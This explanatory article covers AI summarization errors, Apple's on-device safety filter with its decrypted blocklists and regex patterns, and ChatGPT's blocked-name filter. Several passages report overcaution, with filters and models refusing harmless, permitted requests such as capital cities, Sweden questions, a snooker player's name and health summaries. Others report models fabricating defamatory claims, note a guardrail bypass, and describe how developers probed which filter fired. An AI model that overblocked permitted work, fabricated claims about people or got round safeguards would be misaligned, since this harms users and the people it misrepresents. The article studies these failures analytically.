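A blocklist can't help, because a news app has to report real arrests. "Luigi Mangione arrested" would have been true and, at 23 characters, shorter than the 29-character "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", so lack of space doesn't explain that error.

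A developer could instead require the summary to keep certain words from the original, such as "warrant", "accused", "not" and the prefix "anti-". This rule would have caught the errors about Netanyahu and the vaccine lawyer, but not the one about Nadal, which attached a story to the wrong person. It would also reject many good summaries that leave out a minor clause. A grounding check against the original alerts fits the problem better, though it would mean running a model a second time on the phone.

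The correction can be very short, and the Netanyahu line needs only one extra word. In *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of misleading omissions in news previews, models had to correct headlines by adding at most three words.

### AI Forensics' tests of Apple's model

The false headlines are anecdotes, and Apple hasn't said how many error reports it has received. In February 2026, the nonprofit AI Forensics published a systematic test of the underlying model, *On-Device Foundational Biases*. The study looked for social bias, but two of its tests also measured how often the model adds a fact that isn't in the original.

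One test used more than 70,000 short scenarios with two people in different professions and a pronoun that could refer to either. A correct summary would leave the question open. Apple's model tied the pronoun to one of the two people in 77% of cases, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes, such as "she" for the nurse and "he" for the surgeon. So about half of the summaries contained a stereotyped claim with no basis in the text.

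The other test used 900 ambiguous scenarios about characteristics such as disability and sexuality. In one, a text mentioned two clients and said that one had tested positive, without saying which. The model attributed the positive result to the gay client. It invented links like this in 15% of the scenarios, and 72% of those links followed a stereotype.

AI Forensics gave the same scenarios to Google's Gemma3-1B, which has about a third as many parameters as Apple's model. Gemma invented a link in 6% of cases, and 59% of those followed a stereotype, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. Stereotyped inventions therefore appeared in about 11% of the Apple model's summaries and 3.5% of Gemma's.

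A short summary has to omit something, and a further test found that what the model omitted depended on the protagonist's ethnicity. The researchers wrote 200 news stories, made four versions of each with a protagonist of a different ethnicity, and had the model summarize every version ten times, for 8,000 summaries. The summaries mentioned the protagonist's ethnicity 53% of the time for White protagonists, 64% for Black, 86% for Hispanic and 89% for Asian.

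AI Forensics tested the model through Apple's framework for app developers rather than collecting summaries from people's lock screens. Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* describes the framework as giving access to "the same on-device model that powers Apple Intelligence". But Apple trains adapters, small sets of extra parameters that tune the model for one task, and *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile* lists summarization among those tasks. The feature on the phone may therefore behave differently from the model in the test. AppleInsider objects that the researchers made their texts ambiguous on purpose. This is a good reason not to treat 15% as the error rate for ordinary notifications, but it matters less for the comparison with Gemma, since both models received the same texts.

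### Whether shorter text contains more errors

Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. If each statement in a summary has a probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, then a summary with n statements contains at least one error with this probability:

```text
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each statement has a 5% chance of being wrong, a summary of ten statements has a 40% chance of containing an error, and a summary of three has a 14% chance. The shorter summary looks more accurate, although each of its statements is just as likely to be wrong. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found this effect in answers based on documents. Concise answers scored higher on faithfulness (how much of an answer the documents support), but only because they made fewer claims.

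When a model answers from memory, asking for a shorter answer can also make its statements more accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. The main reason seems to be that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first, then fills the remaining space with less reliable details.

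Brevity does harm when a question contains a false assumption. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) used *Phare*, a set of tests from the company Giskard, to compare neutral instructions with ones such as "Answer the question briefly". They found that the short-answer instructions significantly affected 11 of 17 models, lowering their resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. One question, based on a satirical article, asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. Explaining that the story is a joke takes a sentence or two, which is longer than just naming a country.

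Neither experiment closely matches Apple's feature. The model writes a notification summary from text it is given, usually with no false assumption to correct. Even Zhao and colleagues' shortest answers were several times longer than a line on a lock screen.

The closest controlled experiment on summaries is in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026). The researchers had models summarize 100 Arabic texts with and without a 50-word limit, and asked five models to judge the results. The share of unfaithful verdicts fell from 7.20% to 5.04% with the limit, which the researchers present as a benefit of limiting length. Each judge's figures, averaged here over the five models that wrote summaries with and without the limit, make that benefit doubtful.

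| Judge | Unfaithful, no limit | Unfaithful, 50-word limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 13.4% | 2.2% |
| Jais-70B | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| ALLaM | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The whole improvement comes from one judge, Llama. The other four together gave 115 unfaithful verdicts out of 2,000 both with and without the limit. The limit may have removed something that Llama marked as unfaithful in longer summaries, without making the summaries more accurate.

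*Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) reports a similar result. Steering a Llama model toward concise rather than complete summaries lowered its completeness score from 3.51 to 2.79, but its faithfulness score was 0.91, compared with 0.88 for the complete summaries. So asking for a shorter summary mainly removes detail, which matters little if the missing detail is a date but is serious if it is the word "warrant".

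Models drop such details even when they have room for them. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a summary as overgeneralized if, for example, it turned a finding about the patients in a trial into a claim about patients in general. On medical articles, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those experts wrote for a medical journal. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds. Peters and Chin-Yee did not vary the summaries' length, so their study doesn't show that brevity caused the overgeneralizing.

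### Whether the model is too small

Apple's model is much smaller than most of the models in these experiments, and its size could explain the errors better than the length of the summary line. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) found that the smallest Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, had more hallucinations in their summaries than the larger ones. Smaller models in the family also followed length limits less closely.

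In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) asked models of different sizes for brief answers. The accuracy of four large models rose by 26 percentage points, while that of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters fell by 3. This suggests that brevity is riskier for a model the size of Apple's, but the evidence is weak. Hakim used only 115 exam-style questions, chosen because large models had done worse on them than small ones, and did not test summaries. On reading comprehension, the task closest to summarizing, brevity did not help the large models catch up with the small ones.

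Other results suggest that size is not the main cause and that training matters at least as much. Gemma3-1B is smaller than Apple's model but invented less. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, overgeneralized in up to 73% of its summaries, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Summaries from Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how broadly they generalized.

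Apple's model also does fairly well for its size. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, an August 2026 audit, found that the source supported 86.2% of the model's summaries, 12 percentage points more than for a small Llama model and 18 more than for a small Ministral model. The rest, about one in seven, contained something the source didn't support.

None of these experiments tested small and large models on the same news alerts at several summary lengths, which would be the direct way to separate the two causes. The feature's history is a rough substitute. Apple's *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (2025) still describes an on-device model of about 3 billion parameters, and the summaries in iOS 26 were still single lines. If errors did become rarer, as the 9to5Mac writer's experience suggests, Apple reduced them without a much larger model or longer summaries. The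 most likely explanation for the false headlines is that the early model was bad at choosing which words it could safely drop, and a very short line left no room for a second sentence that might have exposed the mistake.

### What a warning label changes

The BBC objected that the summaries were false and that they appeared in its name. Apple's label partly addresses the second objection. A reader who notices "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" can tell that the BBC didn't write the line, although it still appears as a notification from the BBC's app. The red warning is easier to forget, because users see it when they turn the feature on, perhaps months before a false headline arrives.

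The label doesn't make summaries more accurate, and it looks the same on true and false ones. The August audit tested whether features such as an answer's length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence could help people spot the model's confident errors. These features were less useful for spotting errors from Apple's model than those from Gemma, Llama or Ministral. Summaries are meant to make reading the original alerts unnecessary, but a careful reader can still open the group and read them.

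Publishers have little control either. Lane reports that Apple doesn't let senders opt out or influence the summary, so they can only write alerts that are hard to misread. Willison (2024), commenting on the BBC's report, argued that it is irresponsible to let a model summarize headlines without human review. Apple can't review summaries generated privately on a phone, but it could let publishers supply an editor-approved short version of each alert. That would address the BBC's complaint more fully than a label would, though the BBC asked Apple not to bring the summaries back.

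Summaries of messages and email get even less protection. Apple never suspended them, and in iOS 26 they have the italics but not the label. The sender doesn't see the summary, so only the recipient can notice an error.

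## Apple's blocklists and safety filter for on-device apps

AI Forensics tested Apple's summarizing model through the Foundation Models framework, a set of tools for app developers that Apple (2025) introduced. By default, every app that uses the framework runs the model with Apple's safety filter, which combines blocklists with at least one trained classifier. The filter has blocked a snooker player's name, a microphone's model number and, in one test version, questions about the capital of France. Apple has published little about how the filter works, so most of the detail comes from files that an independent developer decrypted and from error messages that developers posted on Apple's forum.

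### From request to answer or error

Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a developer talk, explains that the filter checks both the model's input and its output. A request goes through five steps.

1. The app sends the developer's instructions and a prompt, which may contain the user's own words.
2. The input filter checks both. It also checks tool calls, which Apple counts as input.
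3. The model writes an answer or refuses.
4. The output filter checks the answer.
5. The app receives the answer or an error.

The output filter is there partly for prompts that someone has written to slip past the input filter. In Swift, Apple's programming language, the invented recipe app could handle both outcomes like this:

```swift
do {
    let answer = try await session.respond(to: "A recipe with chicken")
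    show(answer.content)
} catch LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.guardrailViolation {
    show("We couldn't write this recipe. Try another dish.")
}
```

Apple calls the filter "Guardrails", and the app gets a `guardrailViolation` error when it blocks something. The developer has to write the fallback message without knowing which word or subject caused the block. In *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, the developer of one sec, an app that interrupts people when they open social media, describes a serious problem with this. The app has the model talk with users about why they want to scroll, and asks it whether the user seems to be in deep distress, so that the app can show a banner with crisis support. The filter often blocks the model's reply. The app then can't tell a distressed user from one who mentioned some other sensitive subject, and shows no banner.

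A request that passes the input filter can still fail at the third step. One developer's health app writes short summaries of the user's glucose and menstrual cycle data. In *Foundation Models: Model-level refusal regression on iOS 27 beta*, the developer reports that the app worked on iOS 26, but that the model refused every prompt on a test version of iOS 27. Relaxing the filter made no difference because the refusals came from the model. A user would see little difference between a refusal and a block, but the developer needs to know which one happened because no filter setting will fix a refusal.

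### Guided generation

In guided generation, the developer declares a data type and the model must fill it in. The recipe card would look like this:

```swift
@Generable
struct Recipe {
    let title: String
    let steps: [String]
    let minutes: Int
    let warning: String
}
```

`@Generable` marks the type as one the model can produce. `Int` means a whole number, and square brackets mean a list. The declaration takes the place of the JSON schema in the earlier recipe example, and the framework enforces it with constrained decoding. The app gets a finished `Recipe` and doesn't have to parse JSON.

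Apple recommends guided generation to make a small model more reliable, but as with other schemas, the values can still be wrong. When the speakers in Apple's talk asked the model for ten popular bagel flavors, it described a plain bagel as having a ton of toppings. The speakers advise developers not to rely on the model for facts unless the prompt includes verified information.

Apple hasn't published a limit on how complex a type may be. A reply in the forum thread *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning* suggests keeping types flat and simple, checking the finished result and being ready to retry. When the model can't satisfy a type, the app should get an error instead of malformed output.

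An app may also get a very slow answer. A developer reported on the forum in August 2026 that guided requests that normally took 4 to 12 seconds were taking 77 to 170 seconds or longer in test versions of macOS 27. The system log contained thousands of messages about an empty list of permitted tokens, meaning that the grammar had ruled out every possible next token. The developer couldn't exclude a fault in the app, though the same code had worked in an earlier test version.

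### The decrypted rule files

In July 2025, a developer who goes by BlueFalconHD published decrypted copies of the filter's rule files on GitHub. Each file can contain six types of rule.

| Rule | What happens to matching text |
|---|---|
| `reject` | The filter blocks the whole text and the app gets an error |
| `remove` | The filter deletes the phrase and keeps the rest |
| `replace` | The filter swaps the phrase for another |
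| `regexReject`, `regexRemove`, `regexReplace` | The same three effects, but the rule gives a pattern instead of an exact phrase |

Only the reject rules produce an error; the remove and replace rules edit the text silently, so neither the app nor the user finds out that the model wrote something else. This is harmless when the rule corrects a spelling. A commenter on the programming forum Hacker News, trebligdivad, noticed a file that combined many rules about death with replacements that fix the capitalization of Apple's product names. But a badly chosen replacement can damage the text. Another commenter, extraduder_ire, recalled that Yahoo once replaced the programming term "eval" in people's emails to stop malicious code, which turned "medieval" into "medireview".

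Apple keeps separate lists for separate features. Another Hacker News commenter, comex, inferred from a folder name that the list about death applies to summaries the user didn't request, such as notification summaries. If so, the rule makes sense, because someone who receives a text about a death in the family sees the message itself instead of a brisk one-line summary. Blocking too much also does little harm here, since the user can still read the original.

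The list for summaries in Writing Tools, Apple's feature for rewriting and condensing selected text, was far shorter. It rejected only the name of an old racial caricature and the phrase "granular mango serpent". That phrase was probably chosen for testing because real documents are unlikely to contain it. A list for programming tools had a similar string of unrelated words whose initials spell "Xcode", the name of Apple's developer software.

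comex then tried the feature. Writing Tools summarized text that mentioned death, but either of the two listed entries produced the message "Writing Tools aren't designed to work with this type of content." This is good evidence that Apple was using the lists, although comex couldn't tell whether the input filter or the output filter had responded.

The lists also vary by language and region, but they are not always adapted to local concerns. In *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, a discussion on Tildes, a user called tibpoe compared the American and Danish lists for suggested email replies. The American list included "white people" and "illegal immigrant", and the Danish list included translations of both. tibpoe had expected terms from Denmark's own arguments about migration, and concluded that Apple mainly wanted to avoid bad press in America. The Danish list could equally be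 a first draft that Apple had not yet adapted.

### Whole words, substrings and patterns

Google Cloud lets developers match blocklist words in its own AI agents in three ways: whole words, any mention, or a regex pattern. "Any mention" corresponds to a substring search, which finds *kill* in *skillet*. A regex, or regular expression, describes a set of strings.

Suppose a developer wants to keep news of deaths out of automatic summaries. The table compares a whole-word search for "die", a substring search for "die", and the pattern `\b(die|dies|died|dying)\b`, in which `\b` marks the edge of a word and `|` means "or". All three ignore case.

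| Text | About a death? | Whole word | Substring | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her grandfather died on Sunday | Yes | Passes | Blocked | Blocked |
| The old dog is dying | Yes | Passes | Passes | Blocked |
| Her grandfather passed away | Yes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The soldier changed his diet | No | Passes | Blocked | Passes |
| Roll the die twice | No | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

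The whole-word search misses all three mentions of death and blocks only the text about the board game. The substring search catches one mention of death, but it also blocks the text about the soldier, because "soldier" and "diet" both contain "die". Programmers call such false matches the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town with an obscenity in its name. The pattern does best because the developer listed the forms of the verb, but it still can't distinguish the verb "die" from the noun for a game piece.

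A blocklist also doesn't recognize euphemisms. The developer could add "passed away" and "passed on", but the second phrase would also match sentences that have nothing to do with death. junon, reading Apple's patterns about death, gave the example "The client seems to have passed on the proposed changes." A longer list of patterns catches more of the intended texts and usually more unintended ones too.

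Apple's files use patterns for politicians' names. mmaunder copied several of them into the Hacker News discussion, including this one:

```text
(?i)\bBoris\s+Johnson\b
```

The `(?i)` makes the pattern ignore capitals, and `\s+` allows any amount of blank space between the names. The pattern matches "boris johnson" but not "Mr Johnson", so an article that uses only the surname would pass. The entry for the former prime minister of New Zealand misspells Jacinda Ardern's name as "Jacinda Arden", so it can't match the correct spelling. A person skimming the list would probably miss the error, and nothing in the app would report that the rule never matched.

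### Other parts of the filter

Error messages show that Apple uses more than word lists. In the forum thread *Error with guardrailViolation and underlyingErrors*, one message mentions a file called `safety_embedding_deny`. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and similar texts have similar numbers. A deny list of embeddings would presumably block text that resembles a known bad example even if they share no words. Another message includes a safety model labeled `300m`, which probably means 300 million parameters, about a tenth of the size of the main model in iOS 26.

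In the same thread, a new developer asked the model to find the time in "Go to gym at 7PM" and received the error "Prompt may contain sensitive or unsafe content". The actual cause, given further down in the message, was that the embedding file was missing from the computer. An Apple employee called this a bug and suggested ways to download the file again. Blocking everything makes sense when part of a safety filter is missing, but the error's wording leads the developer to look for a problem in the prompt.

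### Harmless text that the filter blocked

Individual developers have reported many false positives on the forum. They posted because something had failed, so their reports can't be used to estimate how often the filter is wrong. In most cases, it is also impossible to tell whether a word list, a pattern or a trained model caused the block.

*FoundationModels Content Sanitizer Blocking Legitimate Text Processing* (2025), one of the first reports, by a developer of a Mac app, describes a block on the filename `F_SEEL_SEX1S.wav`, which refers to a microphone made by sE Electronics. The log message "Sanitizer model found unsafe content" suggests that a trained model made the decision, and a small model could easily react to the letters "sex". A simple substring match would also explain the block, but a whole-word pattern for "sex" would not, because pattern languages normally count digits and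 underscores as parts of a word.

Apple's safety filter became much stricter in the third beta of iOS 26, in July 2025. Developers in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* reported that it blocked political news, articles that mentioned a death and advice about purifying water at a campsite. One found that the model didn't name the capital of France or of several other real countries, but did answer for the fictional Gondor and Westeros. In *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, a developer compared pairs of questions.

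| Question | New York | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| What is the population? | Answered | Blocked |
| What is the size? | Blocked | Blocked |
| What is the landmass? | Answered | Blocked |
| Are people there friendly? | Answered | Blocked |

The filter blocked every tested prompt about Sweden. It also blocked a prompt about the "size" of New York but allowed one about its "landmass", although the two words mean nearly the same thing. A rule against country names might explain the results for Sweden, but not the blocked New York prompt. An Apple employee apologized for "all the headaches" and asked developers to send in their blocked prompts with their language and region settings, which affect the filter. The questions about capitals worked again in the next test version.

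Complaints returned after the public release. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer with an App Store app reports that users began complaining around the time of iOS 26.5 and macOS 26.5, when requests that had worked a couple of weeks earlier failed with filter errors. Apple ships the model and its filter with the operating system, so an update can break a feature in an app even if the app's own code hasn't changed. Apple replied by asking the developer to file a report.

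In August 2026 another developer described a similar problem in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*. The app answers questions about players by looking up verified records on the developer's server. With the default filter, "Tell me about Judd Trump", a request about a professional snooker player, failed every time, and the developer pointed out that renaming the player wasn't an option. The surname is the likely cause, but the politicians' patterns quoted in 2025 match full names and wouldn't have caught a different first name, so either Apple had changed the rules or another part of the filter was responsible.

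Some developers have since had the same problem with Apple's servers. Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) introduced access to Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs Apple's larger models. The service's filter has no permissive setting. In October 2026, the developer of a diving app reported in Apple's *Foundation Models* forum that the server model wouldn't extract the name, year, depth and coordinates of sunken warships from web pages. The developer said it answered about the SS Yongala, which sank in a cyclone.

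To tell which filter had blocked a text, this developer had the app send it again with the instruction to reply only "OK". If the model answered, the input filter had accepted the text, so the output filter must have caused the original block. By this test, the output filter caused six of the eleven blocks and the input filter caused five. The app also retried blocked requests, but all 14 attempts failed.

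The same service was less predictable for a song app. The filter stopped an explanation of Elton John's "Tiny Dancer" after 167 characters. It also blocked an explanation of a Moody Blues song, then allowed one 52 seconds later. The filter may still be consistent, because a model often words its answer differently the second time. One retry is therefore reasonable for the song app, but in the diving app it only wastes the user's time.

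### Why the permissive setting stops at plain text

Apple usually responds to complaints about the on-device filter by recommending a setting called `permissiveContentTransformations`. The Apple employee who apologized on the forum recommended it for tasks such as summarizing news, where the sensitive material is already in the source. The employee said the setting turns the filter off, but warned that the model might still refuse.

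The setting partly solved the snooker developer's problem. With it, the model looked up Judd Trump and wrote a factual paragraph about him. But the app needed guided generation so that the model could choose between a player card, a match card, a rankings table and other parts of the screen. The same question failed again when the app used guided generation. According to Apple's documentation, the setting applies only when the model produces a plain string, and guided generation keeps the default filter.

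Apple doesn't give a reason in its forum replies. The phrase "content transformations" in the setting's name suggests rewriting or condensing text that the user already has, so the result goes back to a person who knows the source and can judge it. With guided generation, the result goes to the app's code, which may file it, act on it or display it as a fact, so Apple may want the full filter there. If that is Apple's reason, it doesn't suit the snooker app, which fills its cards with verified data.

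The developer suggested having the model return only a card type and a player's number, such as `playerCard(playerId: 12)`, and letting the app fill in the name, nationality and date of birth from its own records. This design is good regardless of the filter, because the model can't misspell a name or invent a birthday if it doesn't write them. But it would fix the false positive only if the output filter caused it, since the user's question would still contain "Judd Trump" and go through the input filter.

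Developers can also ask for JSON as plain text under the permissive setting and have the app parse it. They would then lose the guarantee that the answer fits the declared type, so the app would need the checks and retries that guided generation was meant to replace.

Guided generation can also make blocks less likely. On Apple's servers, four of the diving app's six blocked answers got through when the app asked for a type with fixed fields, perhaps because the fields left little room for details about the war. The app's developer also tried the on-device model with the permissive setting. It never refused, but it made up facts about the wrecks, and a wrong depth is worse for a diver than an error message.

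### Apple's advice to developers

Apple tells developers to treat its filter as the bottom of four layers. The second layer is the developer's instructions, which the model is trained to prioritize over the prompt and which should never contain the user's text. The third is control over what users can send. A chatbot has to accept anything, but another app can wrap the user's words in its own prompt or offer a fixed set of prompts. The top layer is checks specific to the app. For a trivia game, Apple suggests a deny list of keywords to avoid unsuitable subjects, or a trained classifier if the developer has the expertise to build one.

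Apple compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where something falls through only if the holes line up. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of harmful answers. If they fail independently, only 0.1% get past all three. Layers tend to miss some of the same answers, so the real figure would be higher. Adding layers also increases false positives. If each layer wrongly blocks 2% of harmless answers, again independently, the three together block 5.9%. A developer who adds a deny list on top of Apple's filter can expect more false positives like the Judd Trump case.

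The layers need to back each other up. SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* reports that security researchers got text past Apple's input and output filters and that Apple added protections in iOS 26.4.

Some risks require changing the app instead of adding another filter. Apple's example is a list of bagel flavors, which may contain nuts or other allergens. There is no reason for a word filter to block "almond", so Apple recommends showing an allergy warning on the screen or letting users set their dietary restrictions. The developer writes the warning, so it appears even when the model doesn't generate one.

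Apple's advice on handling errors depends on whether a feature runs on its own or the user asked for it. If the recipe app suggests a dish each morning and the filter blocks it, the app can simply show nothing, because the user wasn't expecting a suggestion. If the user has asked for lemon chicken and is waiting, the app should explain that it can't process the request and, ideally, offer another choice. Apple's image generator, Image Playground, lets people undo the prompt that caused the error. Apple also advises developers to test these failures before release. Testing matters most for features that fail silently, because users rarely complain about a suggestion they never saw, and the developer will learn of false positives only if the app logs them.

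## ChatGPT's blocked names

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer", and they soon found five more names with the same effect. OpenAI had built the filter in 2023, partly to stop ChatGPT from making up claims about particular people. It works like the recipe app's blocklist, except that the entries are people's names. A name block is quick to add, but it hides true statements along with false ones and doesn't correct the false ones. Two pending complaints under European data protection law seek more than a name block.

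### What users saw

Someone asked about the name David Mayer on Reddit on November 26, and many more people tried it in ChatGPT over the following weekend. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that any prompt containing the name produced the messages "I'm unable to produce a response" and "There was an error generating a response" and ended the chat. The same thing happened when a user typed the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to reverse it. Only the answer would have contained the name in its normal form, so the filter was evidently checking ChatGPT's output.

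Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, has one of the other blocked names. In his *Atlantic* essay, reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025), he describes asking ChatGPT who founded the center, which studies the internet. ChatGPT named two of his colleagues but left him out, although he is also a founder. When he pressed it, it began again and broke off, sometimes before his name and sometimes a couple of syllables into it. This would be expected if a separate program reads the answer while ChatGPT is still streaming it. Checking each full answer before showing any of it would slow the app for everyone, though very few answers contain a blocked name.

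The blocked names caused no errors in OpenAI's programming interface, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). The model could therefore write the names, and only the ChatGPT app blocked them. Another company building an app on the same model would have had to write its own filter to block them.

### The six names

| Name | Who it probably refers to | Known complaint |
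|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison |
| Jonathan Turley | Law professor at George Washington University | Wrote publicly about an invented harassment accusation |
| Guido Scorza | Board member of Italy's data protection authority | Publicized a request to delete his data |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Law professor at Harvard | None |
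| David Faber | Reporter at the television channel CNBC | None known |
| David Mayer | Unclear | None known |

Hood's name was probably the first to be blocked. In early 2023 ChatGPT falsely stated that he had been in prison for bribery, when he was a whistleblower who had exposed corporate misconduct. Hood threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. Ars Technica reports that the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. By the middle of that year, ChatGPT was stopping its answers when it reached his name.

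Turley (2024) describes his own case in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*. ChatGPT had written that he faced a sexual harassment claim over a 2018 trip to Alaska with law students, while he taught at Georgetown. There was no such claim or trip, he has never taught at Georgetown, and the *Washington Post* article that ChatGPT cited doesn't exist. He didn't sue, and he says OpenAI never contacted him.

A lawsuit doesn't seem to put a name on the list. Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, but ChatGPT wrote his name normally when Ars Technica tried it. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* complained that Ars Technica had only guessed at why most of the names were blocked. The reporter, Benj Edwards, replied in the comments that the filter's origin and purpose were known. Zittrain's essay, published two weeks later, mostly supports Edwards on both points, but OpenAI wouldn't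 discuss any individual case with Zittrain except his own.

### OpenAI's explanation

By December 3, ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again. When asked about him, it replied that the name could refer to several people and asked for more context, according to Entrepreneur. An OpenAI spokesperson said that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name". Mind Matters' *Why does OpenAI’s ChatGPT crash at the name “David Mayer”?* quotes a TechCrunch report in which the company attributed the error to internal privacy tools and declined to give details. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* confirmed that the other five names still produced errors.

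OpenAI told Zittrain that it blocks a tiny number of names, either because of privacy requests or because the model keeps making things up about the person. It said the filter was a patch from early 2023 that it had barely changed since, and that a more refined version was on its to-do list. Zittrain had never complained, but around 2023 someone at OpenAI spot-checked the names of a few professors, saw what ChatGPT invented about him and added him to the list.

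OpenAI didn't say which David Mayer the tool had flagged, why, or for how long. One candidate is a theater historian in Manchester who died in 2023. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* includes a *New York Times* report on the trouble he had in his last years because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used his name. Some people suspected, without evidence, that it was David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family. 404 Media counted five threads about the name on Reddit's conspiracy forum.

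A clearer fallback message might have prevented some of this, but a message saying that a person had asked for privacy would reveal the request. When The Independent asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to write the name, the reply suggested "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets". This reads like a guess, since the filter was separate from the model and the model had no obvious source of information about it.

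### Why an exact-name rule misfires

Suppose a model falsely accuses Maria Lind, a fictional dentist, of stealing from her patients. The developer responds by blocking every answer that contains "Maria Lind".

| Answer | Repeats the false claim? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Lind stole from her patients | Yes | Blocked |
| Maria Lind is a dentist in Elmford | No | Blocked |
| Class list: Tom Reyes, Maria Lind, Ada Cole | No | Blocked |
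| Maria K. Lind stole from her patients | Yes | Passes |
| Elmford's only dentist stole from her patients | Yes | Passes |

The rule gets only the first answer right. It blocks a true statement about the dentist and a class list that includes a different Maria Lind, and it lets through two versions of the accusation that anyone in Elmford would understand. ChatGPT's real filter had the same faults. It allowed Zittrain's name if his middle initial was included, much as Apple's patterns for politicians' names miss an article that uses only the surname. Ars Technica also pointed out that a teacher with a student called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Hundreds or thousands of people may share that name, but blocking a very rare name would affect hardly anyone else.

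A third party could also end a user's session by placing a blocked name in text that ChatGPT was going to read.

A narrower rule could block the name only when it appears near a word from the accusation, which for Turley might be "harassment". This rule would also block an accurate answer about what happened to him, because that answer would say that ChatGPT invented a harassment claim. Distinguishing the correction from the false claim requires interpreting what the sentence means, which a list of words can't do.

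### The case for blocking and the case against it

The main argument for blocking is that nothing else works as quickly or reliably. A language model has no entry for Brian Hood that an engineer can edit. It builds each answer from patterns in text, and further training can make a false claim less likely but can't rule it out for every possible question. Zittrain, who dislikes the filter, accepts that a coarse one is the only way to be sure of removing a particular word. Blocking Hood's name also covers the most likely way to prompt the false claim, since a person who wants to know about him will probably type his name.

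Techdirt is less sympathetic to the people who complained. It calls name blocks a cheap way to avoid nuisance legal threats and doubts that they can last. It holds whoever publishes a model's output without checking it responsible for any false claims. By that reasoning, OpenAI didn't owe Hood a block or a correction. But holding publishers responsible doesn't help someone whose neighbor or employer believes a false claim from ChatGPT and never publishes it.

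Turley objects that OpenAI blocked his name instead of correcting the error. Someone who had read the harassment story and went back to ChatGPT to check it would have found an error message, with no sign that the story was false. A filter in ChatGPT also doesn't affect other products. In 2023 the *Washington Post* found that Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, repeated the claim about Turley.

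Turley also asks whether people should have a right to be known, alongside the right to be forgotten, and concedes that US law has no precedent for it. Such a right seems excessive as a response to a block by a single chatbot, since he still appeared in search engines and other AI systems. His complaint about the lack of recourse is stronger, because OpenAI never told him about the block and he had no obvious way to appeal it.

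Zittrain wants companies to disclose this kind of intervention. His model is Lumen, a database at his center that records changes Google makes to its search results after legal demands. Disclosure would suit his own case, because he hadn't asked for his name to be blocked and had nothing to hide. It is harder for someone like Scorza, or for a private person who doesn't want attention, because a public list of blocked names would publicize the people who asked to be left alone. Lumen doesn't yet cover Google's privacy removals, for similar reasons.

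A name block makes most sense as a temporary measure for a private person with a rare name and a serious false accusation against them. Blocking the name of a mayor or a law professor hides years of public work to suppress one false story.

### noyb's complaints in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. A name filter arguably neither erases nor corrects the data, because the model can still produce the inaccurate claim and only the app blocks it.

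The Vienna-based privacy nonprofit noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI over this rule. The first, announced in *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), concerns a wrong date of birth. The complaint called the person only a "public figure", but Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him. OpenAI replied that correcting the date was technically impossible, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports, and offered instead to filter or block the data on certain prompts. Jobs & Hire's *ChatGPT Faces Another EU Privacy Complaint After Failing to Correct Misinformation* (2024) gives prompts with his name as an example.

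The second complaint is about a far worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the answer, which noyb (2025) quotes in its complaint of March 20, 2025, Holmen had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened. But ChatGPT got his hometown and the number and sex of his children right, and the age gap it gave for two of the boys was close to the real one. These details would make the story more believable to anyone who knew him.

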